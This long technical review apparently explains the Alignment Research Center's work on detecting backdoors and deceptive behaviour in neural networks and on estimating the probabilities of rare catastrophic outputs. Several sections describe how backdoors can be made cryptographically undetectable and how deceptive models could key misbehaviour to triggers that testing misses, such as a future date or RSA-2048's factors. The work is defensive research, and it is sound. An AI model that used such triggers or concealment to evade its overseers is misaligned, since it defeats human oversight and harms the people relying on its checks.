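To see where the upper limit comes from, suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and the class contains all labelings of ten inputs. The attacker gives nine inputs a probability of 0.1% each, leaving 99.1% for the tenth, and labels the nine at random. If the trigger is one of the nine, the attacker flips its label, which produces another random labeling, so the defender has to guess. If the trigger is the tenth input, flipping its label would change the output 99.1% of the time, far more than ε allows, so the defender wins by accepting. The defender's chance of winning is therefore at most 99.1% plus half of 0.9%, or 99.55%.

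The guarantee comes from a method ARC calls distillation plus ensembling. The defender trains a new function on a small random sample of outputs from the function being tested, then uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the result differs from the actual output. The new functions should predict what the original would have output without the backdoor, because their training samples probably don't include the input that triggers it.

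The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably includes no inputs the attacker changed. With d = 10 and ε = 1 in 10,000, the proof uses samples of 2,000 inputs. Each sample then has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input, which is low enough for a majority vote to work. By a classical theorem, a predictor trained on a sample of this size with no changed inputs is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. The proof uses this to show that the majority vote fails at most about 1% of the time on the original function and 2% on the backdoored one, for an average of at most about 1.5%.

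At first sight, this suggests that deceptive models should be detectable in principle, because ARC argues that ε would probably be small compared with 1/d. If ε were larger, and the number of training examples were roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the deceptive model would often misbehave during training, and training would correct it.

But the method works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about its situation. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Christiano and colleagues therefore find defenses based on learning unsatisfying, and the defense in their proof also takes exponential time.

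ARC has more hope for a second method, which draws a random function from F, strongly favoring those close to the function under test, and compares the two functions' outputs. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, the defender might approximate this method by making small random changes to the weights, without retraining. This might even catch bad behavior in the original function. However, both methods look for a more "normal" function nearby, and ARC worries that such methods may also favor deceptive strategies.

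### Defense in a reasonable time

A class is efficiently defendable if some method reaches any desired confidence in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. The limit on ε may shrink only polynomially as the inputs get longer or the required confidence rises.

The corresponding notion for learning is efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. It requires a polynomial-time algorithm that, given random examples of a function in F, usually finds a rule with a low error rate. The defender can use such an algorithm for the training step in distillation plus ensembling, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

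The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Among 2ⁿ completely random functions, any two almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f*, and the defender can accept everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because it can't predict a function's other outputs from the ones it has seen.

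This example is a little unfair, since there is never a backdoor to detect. Christiano and colleagues fixed this by letting each function contain one explicit exception, such as "on this input, output 1". The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the exception in the function's description. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that pseudorandom functions, which only look random, could replace the shared random source. They had no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and considered finding one a central challenge.

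### Decision trees

In some natural classes, defense is at least much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives 1 in 2ᵏ of them.

Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and the attacker may change fewer than 1 in 100 million inputs. The defender runs the tree once and rejects it if the run checks 14 or more different bits. Each leaf that deep receives fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, so together they receive less than 1%. The defender therefore accepts the original tree at least 99% of the time.

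For the same reason, the trigger has at least a 99% chance of reaching a leaf of the original tree after 13 bits or fewer. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If both trees check at most 13 bits on the trigger, these inputs make up at least 1 in 2²⁶ of all inputs, or about 1 in 67 million, which is more than the attacker may change. The backdoored tree must therefore check at least 14 bits on the trigger, and the defender rejects it.

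This defense looks at how the tree reached its answer, without trying the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses mechanistic. They hope that a mechanistic defense might also work against deceptive models, because it could identify the part of the network that infers that training is over. However, they had few examples, and one by ARC's Thomas Read suggests that such defenses will need some sophistication.

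Read's original function is "the last two bits are both 1". His backdoored function differs on one input, the trigger, where every bit is 1 except the last. The backdoored function could be written as "the last two bits are both 1, or all bits but the last are 1". The second half of that formula is almost never true, so a detector would easily notice when it is. But Read found an equivalent formula in which each gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that looks for unusual activity at individual gates finds nothing odd, even on the trigger, so a defense might have to rewrite the formula before examining it.

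### Indistinguishability obfuscation

For circuits in general, rewriting may be impossible in practice. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that transforms a circuit without changing its behavior. If two circuits have the same size and behavior, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2021 cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls constructions that depend on indistinguishability obfuscation far from practical.

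Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscators and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. An attacker can change a circuit's output on just one of its 2ⁿ inputs, and an efficient defender will do only negligibly better than a coin flip.

The original circuit in the proof computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. This key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key still gives the right output at every other input, but reveals nothing about the output at that one. The proof compares three obfuscated circuits.

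| Circuit | Key it contains | Output on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Full key | Correct |
| Intermediate | Key punctured at the trigger | Correct, stored separately |
| Backdoored | Key punctured at the trigger | Wrong, stored separately |

The first two circuits behave identically, so a defender can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. The second and third differ only in one stored bit. The correct value of that bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, so the defender can't tell whether the stored one is right. Because neither change can be detected, the defender can't distinguish the first circuit from the third either.

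A defender with unlimited time would not have this problem. If the inputs have 100 bits and the class has a VC dimension of a million, the bound from the previous theorem limits that defender's chance of losing to about 1 in 10²³. The circuit contains the information needed to detect the trigger, but no efficient method can extract it.

### What this implies for finished weights

A perfect anomaly detector would win the backdoor game by flagging the trigger and passing ordinary inputs. Neural networks can express essentially anything that circuits can, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can work on every network given only the final weights, the new input and a supply of normal inputs. ARC's plan therefore needs either a restriction on the networks it has to handle or more information about them.

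The theorem concerns the worst case, and ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such precise obfuscation. It considers looser obfuscation much more plausible, since people still understand little of what happens inside most trained networks. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether this looser obfuscation is nearly as hard to undo, which the proof doesn't address.

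More information would help in the case of the theorem, because anyone with the full key could easily detect the trigger. Hilton (2024) called this a silver lining in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*. ARC has proposed a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, much as developers can watch a network train. In other variants, the original function has to come from training on a dataset, the attacker has limited computing power, or the attacker may choose any trigger that passes some computationally demanding test. A trigger chosen to pass such a test would be closer to deception than a random one.

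### Later results on backdoors

Some researchers have tried to make backdoors harmless without detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo 100 is wrong on 15% of inputs, and we want 58 + 67. We pick a random number, say 31, and ask the program for 58 + 31, then 67 − 31, and then the sum of the two answers. Each question on its own is random, so corrupting the answer to 58 + 67 gains an attacker nothing. All three answers are right at once more than half the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers gives the correct result, 25.

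Their theorems extend this idea to several kinds of prediction problem, including those where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The attacker in their model may choose the input, which ARC's game doesn't allow, and the defender doesn't need to see the weights. But the true answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has found one for questions like whether a diamond is in a vault.

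Bogdanov and colleagues strengthened the 2022 result on judging whole models. They consider deep networks with a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that can't stretch or shrink distances too much. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret change any input substantially while leaving the output almost unchanged. The backdoored networks follow nearly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, but finding one without the trainer's secret is computationally infeasible. The secret need not correspond to any extra mechanism in the network, so looking for an added part would miss this backdoor.

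Other backdoors are easier to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognize triggers, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker can run the same procedure and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. This doesn't contradict ARC's theorem, because the attacker in ARC's game chooses the backdoored function directly.

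Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under another rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker's models memorized most of their training examples, but both sides' models had only about 50% accuracy on new lists.

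The defender in these experiments starts with labeled triggers, which may be hard to get. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text, Kaneko could often get usable examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers, but most attempts failed when the set had ten strings. Developers worried about a deceptive model would be in a worse position, because they would have no examples of the clue that triggers the deception, and no attacker would have put any in the training data.

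## Competing with random sampling as the test of an explanation

Even without an example of the trigger, developers could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train it to lower that estimate. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) bases this plan on a catastrophe detector, C, which returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C might be a group of language models that investigate each output at length. If M is the model and D is a probability distribution over inputs, the chance of a catastrophe is E[C(M(x))], the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D. Developers would train M to lower this number while an opposing program searched for a D that raises it.

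One problem is that a model smarter than the detector C could fool it. ARC hopes to add an anomaly detector that flags any output C has passed for an unusual reason, so this part of the plan depends on MAD working. The other problem remains even if C is perfect, because the average may be too small to measure by sampling. Someone who runs the model 10,000 times and sees no catastrophe can't tell whether the probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. The difference matters because a model in use may process far more inputs than anyone tested, and because rare inputs can become common when circumstances change.

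### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC uses an example to show how knowledge of structure could help. A detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of M, C and D shows that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

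Three million samples give only a very rough estimate. With a million samples for each condition, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one condition never appears. A hundred million for each would reduce the typical error to about 17% and still require only a tiny fraction of the samples that direct sampling needs. The larger risk is that the conditions are not independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

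Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to trigger it with fake newspaper articles, but an intelligent model may detect inconsistencies, such as an implausible president. They could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, so that some combination would convince the model, even if they never find out which. An estimator might then identify three neurons that each check one detail and determine that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once, without needing an input that makes them do so.

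### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating such probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and drew each token independently. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model giving its highest score to one particular token. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, then selected up to 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token.

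Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts as a thousandth of a hit when it produces the target token. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) favors input tokens that tend to raise the target token's score, and treats each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

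The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a statistical model to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Gaussian logit difference (GLD) fits a roughly bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It applies the presumption of independence to these parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and QLD counts how many would produce the target.

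Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. Plain sampling would nearly always return zero, so the table shows the best single guess for all the tokens in its place.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
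|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (best constant guess) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every size, and QLD beat plain sampling. QLD improved with many more samples but leveled off at a worse loss than the importance sampling methods, which indicates that the two parts of the activations are not really independent. Hilton concluded that methods that don't rely on a model's internals were "in the lead". But QLD analyzes only the last layer, so the experiment gives little evidence about what an explanation of the whole network could do.

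Importance sampling also has to find inputs that cause the event, a limitation that these small models don't expose. If the catastrophe is that a model outputs one particular cryptographic hash, nobody can find such an input in a reasonable time, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate immediately. Wu and Hilton add that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, whereas extrapolation could give developers something new to train against.

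The ranking is less secure than the table suggests. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens a probability of zero, while QLD tended to overestimate their probabilities.

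Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method, which moves a population of simulated activations toward the rare event in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each stage. For example, nine stages with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of 1 in a billion. With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The "true" probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in 2³² samples.

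### Objections to estimating low probabilities

Matolcsi regards Wu and Hilton's study as a negative result for ARC's methods. This is fair, though the result concerns one simple method. In *Low Probability Estimation*, one of his 2025 posts, he argues that the eventual task is far harder than anything in the experiments. His example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely routes lead to that ending that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

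Matolcsi also doubts that an estimator could deal with real inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 1 prompt in 125 billion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and the model's weights may not contain this fact. ARC answers that an estimate only has to be as accurate as the information in the model allows. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but says it leaves little hope of predicting ordinary misbehavior, because a model usually contains no information about how often its triggers will occur.

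After a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it means to know as much as the model, or as much as the training process. He understands one version, in which a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely it is to receive the signal for a coup. But extracting that estimate is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he doesn't see how tracking probabilities through a network would help.

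Winer's answer in ARC's 2026 overview is to treat the data and the model differently. Developers should measure facts about the world, such as how often people ask for help with homework. This is safer than judging the model by its samples, because training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people and nothing has done that to the world. This explains why the two should be treated differently, but it doesn't supply the missing correlation between unkind and untrue prompts when both are too rare to measure. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

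Developers could also ignore the absolute value of the estimate and use it only as a training signal. Matolcsi finds this more promising, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be useful. He still expects it to be hard to describe distributions of realistic inputs on which a model might misbehave, and worries that training would exploit errors in the estimator instead of making the model safer. A model could also misbehave only in response to a trigger that such distributions are unlikely to include. In Christiano's example, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor today. Almost any distribution gives those factors a negligible probability, so the estimated risk would be too small to affect training.

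Hilton suggests that testers could specify a distribution they cannot sample from, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". An estimator might be able to work from the description alone. Testers could then use a distribution concentrated on the correct factors, but they would still have to think of the signal. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

### The matching sampling principle

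In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as the standard of accuracy for mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a model's structure. This standard doesn't require precise estimates of arbitrary probabilities. ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

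The Alignment Research Center states the principle for a single function that combines the model and the detector. Let M(θ, x) be the function's output, where M is the architecture, θ is the list of parameters and x is a random string of bits. Realistic inputs fit this form if part of the function turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals. For a given θ, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the output over all x.

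The first version says that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π that is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, G must meet three requirements:

- Its running time is at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the model.
- Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²σ².
- It is mechanistic.

The first two requirements come from sampling. The average of 1/ε² random outputs has an expected squared error of ε²σ². If ε is 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 runs. For a model that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, σ² is 1/4, so the typical error is 0.005. ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the parameters. It also thinks that an object with much more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence.

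This version does not work because π can just state the value of μ. The estimator could then copy the answer without any understanding of the model. To prevent this, ARC gives the function another input, a random context c, so its output becomes M(θ, c, x). Let μ(c) and σ²(c) be the mean and variance over x when c is fixed. The explanation may depend on θ but not on c, and the new error requirement is

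average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of σ²(c).

An explanation now has to help answer many questions that nobody knew when it was written. A 30-bit context has about a billion possible values, so a table of all the answers would be far too long for a model with a million parameters. A table for a 10-bit context would have only 1,024 answers and could fit, so the repair works only when there are many possible contexts. ARC asks for accuracy on average over c because c might itself be a program that M runs. Accuracy for every c would then require predicting even the hardest program without an explanation of it.

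This main version requires only that an explanation exist, while the "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, into parameters θ. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into π and takes at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. The requirements on G are the same, except that the error is averaged over both c and s. If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the total running time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

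G does not have to check that π is true. Suppose T tries many random settings of θ and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An algorithm with access to the search could report the high average, but there may be no short way to prove it from the finished parameters.

ARC also uses an average-case version, in which the parameters are random and no explanation is needed. The versions differ mainly in who chooses the parameters and the explanation.

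| Version | Parameters | Explanation | Error averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Any | The most helpful one of limited length | Nothing |
| Main | Any | The most helpful one of limited length | Contexts |
| Train and explain | Result of a training algorithm | Result of an algorithm about as fast as training | Contexts and training seeds |
| Average case | Random | None | Parameters |

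The claim can also be stated in two other forms. The first removes ε by building the samples into the architecture. A new model runs the old one on m inputs and averages the results, so its variance is σ²/m and it takes m times as long to run. Matching a single run of the new model is therefore the same as matching m runs of the old one. The second form takes M to be a machine that can run any program for a limited number of steps. A single estimator for this machine would cover every architecture, since a program can imitate any of them.

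### What "mechanistic" means

All of these versions depend on the word "mechanistic", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. ARC explains it by contrasting deduction with sampling, as it did in its 2022 work. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an average output of 0 for a model with n-bit inputs, and 100 runs all return 1. A mechanistic estimator should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would estimate it as 1. If the model outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator is allowed to return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

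In ARC's overview, Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12, or 2 × 2 × 3, has three. We might start by presuming that half the numbers have an even count and that knowing one number's count doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose we then check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have an even count. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%, but the mechanistic estimate rises only to about 50.000002%, because it changes only for the numbers we checked.

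We could have picked those 1,000 numbers at random without making the second estimate any less mechanistic. ARC had earlier proposed avoiding random sampling as a rough test of whether an estimate is mechanistic, while admitting that the test was not entirely correct. Winer's rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, whether of the model, its neurons, or any complicated object built from the model. Under this rule, we can't infer from 100 samples that two neurons are correlated. QLD isn't mechanistic by this standard either, since it measures correlations between activations on sampled inputs.

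The rule is this strict because a deceptive model, or part of one, might behave well on exactly the inputs that someone checks. Winer also associates the word with breaking a model into simple pieces that can't conspire. Looking at neurons one at a time isn't enough, because deception could come from how they interact.

The MSP probably relies too heavily on the word "mechanistic", which is undefined. Plain sampling meets the other requirements on average, so the principle would be trivial without that word. A defender of the MSP could reject an awkward case by disputing whether an estimator was mechanistic, and a critic could reject a success in the same way. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a similar difficulty about how ARC distinguishes facts that need an explanation from those that don't. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied there that its answers in 2026 were "less ambiguous,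 more falsifiable", but he did not claim to have a definition.

ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide research. This seems right for simple cases, such as an algorithm that calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer. Whether a method is mechanistic also matters less when it clearly beats sampling, because a more accurate estimate with the same compute is useful either way. But Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling can also beat plain sampling, and it doesn't explain anything. Beating sampling is therefore not enough to show that an algorithm provides the kind of understanding ARC wants for anomaly detection.

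### From matching sampling to beating it

Random samples are usually representative, so sampling is hard to beat without some knowledge of the function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a circuit with 100 input bits to explain why a mechanistic estimator should at least match sampling. A simple argument gives an estimate of 50% for how often the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A difference this large can't be due to chance across so many inputs, so ARC expects some structure to be responsible.

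Perhaps several gates reuse the same input. Then π can identify them, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, which is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only needs to specify those bits, and G can check the combinations itself. With 1,024 runs, G gets the exact answer, while the same number of random samples typically gives an error of about 1.6 percentage points. With 512 runs, G can check half the combinations and guess 50% for the rest, which gives about half the typical error of sampling.

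The advantage with 512 runs is small because the 1,024 outputs have no further pattern. ARC asks an estimator only to match sampling because the principle has to cover such cases, where no method can do much better. Trained networks should have a great deal of structure that a mechanistic estimator could use but plain sampling would not. ARC therefore expects that an estimator that matches sampling for every θ would beat it substantially on trained networks, except perhaps when ε is tiny.

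This is a hope about how such an estimator would work and does not follow from the error bound. Plain sampling also meets the bound in expectation, without gaining anything from structure. The bound is especially weak for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a billion and the budget is 65,536 runs. The expected squared error of sampling is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, while an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. That estimator would meet the bound while assigning every such catastrophe a probability of zero. The bound rules it out only when the budget approaches a billion runs, which is when sampling starts to work anyway. For the use that motivates the plan, ARC has to beat sampling by a wide margin.

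To refute the principle, someone would have to find a function whose average can be measured by sampling but which has no short explanation that is good enough. It would be hard to show that no such explanation exists, because ARC can attribute any failure to an incomplete explanation. ARC's expectation about trained networks is easier to test. If an estimator matched sampling across many kinds of random network, was given explanations of trained ones, and still did no better than sampling with the same amount of computation, there would be little reason to think that matching sampling on random networks leads to beating it on trained ones.

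## Estimating the outputs of random and very small networks

ARC has tested the matching sampling principle mostly on random functions. These functions have no structure from training, so an estimator can work from the weights alone, without an explanation.

### Random half-spaces

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center started with a problem in geometry. A vector v defines a half-space, the set of points x whose dot product v·x is at least 0. Given k random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the chance that a random direction x lies in all k half-spaces. Each half-space acts like a neuron that outputs 1 if x is inside it and 0 otherwise, so this chance is the average product of the k outputs. Estimating it by sampling 1/ε² random directions takes time proportional to kn/ε².

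Each half-space contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ for the chance that a random direction lies in all k of them. The exact chance differs because random vectors are only approximately perpendicular. For two unit vectors with v₁·v₂ = 0.1, it is 0.26594 instead of 0.25.

ARC's method replaces the product of outputs with a polynomial. Only the direction of x matters, so we can draw its coordinates independently from a bell curve. The best straight-line approximation to the first neuron's output is then 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π). Multiplying this line by the second neuron's actual output and averaging gives 1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π). This equals 0.26592, which is very close to the exact answer.

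The algorithm repeats this step for each additional vector, multiplying its current polynomial by the next neuron's output and replacing the result with the best approximation of degree d or less. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. To compete with sampling, d has to be the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, for example, matching 10,000 samples requires polynomials of degree 2. The hard part was making each step fast enough, which ARC did by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on). The average product of any two different Hermite polynomials over a bell curve is zero, so dropping the higher ones leaves the best approximation of lower degree.

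The same approach works for some other average products of random functions. One example is the share of TRUE-or-FALSE assignments that satisfy a random logical formula made of short clauses. The formula holds when every clause holds, so this share is the average, over all assignments, of a product with one factor per clause. Another example is the permanent of a grid of random +1s and −1s, because permanents can also be written as average products. For instance, the permanent of the grid with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) is 8, which is the average of s₁s₂(4s₁ + 2s₂)(2s₁ + s₂) over the four ways of setting s₁ and s₂ to +1 or −1.

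In 2025 ARC had no general solution for vectors that favor some directions over others, and none for vectors produced by a learning algorithm.

### Cumulants in a two-neuron network

ARC next studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. Its method, cumulant propagation, calculates statistics of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer.

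Cumulants describe how variables behave separately and together. The first cumulant of X, κ(X), is its average. The second cumulant, κ(X, Y), is the covariance of X and Y, so κ(X, X) is the variance of X. The third, κ(X, Y, Z), is the average product of the three variables' deviations from their averages, and κ(X, X, X) measures how lopsided X is. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, and each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. For two variables, this gives E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y). Cumulants beyond the second measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, and they are all zero if the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve.

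Matrix multiplication is easy to handle, because the cumulants of a weighted sum can be computed exactly from the joint cumulants of the variables in it. For example, the variance of 2X − Y is 4κ(X, X) − 4κ(X, Y) + κ(Y, Y).

The nonlinear function requires an approximation. Covariance propagation, the simplest version that tracks connections between neurons, assumes that the values entering the function are jointly Gaussian. For a function φ and two neurons with inputs Z₁ and Z₂, the covariance of the outputs is then

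Cov(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)) = a₁b₁c + a₂b₂c²/2 + a₃b₃c³/6 + …,

where c is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are the Hermite coefficients of φ for the first neuron, which specify how much of each Hermite polynomial φ contains. The b's are the coefficients for the second neuron. For ReLU and an input with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the first three coefficients are 1/2, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and 0.

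Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which each have variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.6. After ReLU, each neuron's output has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. In the series for the covariance of the two outputs, the first term is 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.150 and the second is 0.399² × 0.6²/2 ≈ 0.029. These add up to 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180.

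Suppose the next layer computes u = 2 × (first output) − (second output) and applies ReLU again. The average of u is 0.399, and its variance is about 0.99, from the formula for the variance of 2X − Y. If u followed a bell curve with this average and variance, the average of ReLU(u) would be 0.627. But the third cumulant of u is 1.28, and accounting for it lowers the estimate by 0.032.

| Statistics included | Estimated average of ReLU(u) |
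|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 0.744 |
| Covariance as well | 0.627 |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.595 |
| Exact answer | 0.521 |

The final estimate is still 14% too high, mainly because the distribution of u is far from a bell curve. About 35% of the time, z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which makes u exactly 0. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of contributions, so the distribution of its input is usually much closer to a bell curve, and a few cumulants describe it better.

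### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for networks with n neurons in every layer. The weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as is common at the start of training. Given the weights of one particular network, the method estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs.

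Wu and colleagues extended the existing method of covariance propagation to cumulants of any order K. The covariance of two different neurons in a wide network is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms of the series quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. In the two-neuron example, the first two terms would give a variance of 0.330 instead of 0.341, and a wider network would have a similar error. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, does something similar for higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, and tracks one extra number when K is odd. When Wu and colleagues removed these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width.

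With the adjustments, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs to match this, and each run takes about n² operations because every layer multiplies by an n × n matrix, for a total of about nᴷ⁺². The basic algorithm takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. For K of 3 or more, a "factorized" version stores the largest set of cumulants in compressed form and takes about nᴷ operations. At width 256, there are about 17 million combinations of three neurons, so not having to write them all out makes a large difference.

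Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the time needed to reach a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over random weights.

| Method | Time, up to a constant factor | Condition on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² | None |
| Basic algorithm | n²/ε² | ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n |
| Factorized algorithm | n/ε² | Same, and ε² is at most of order 1/n² |

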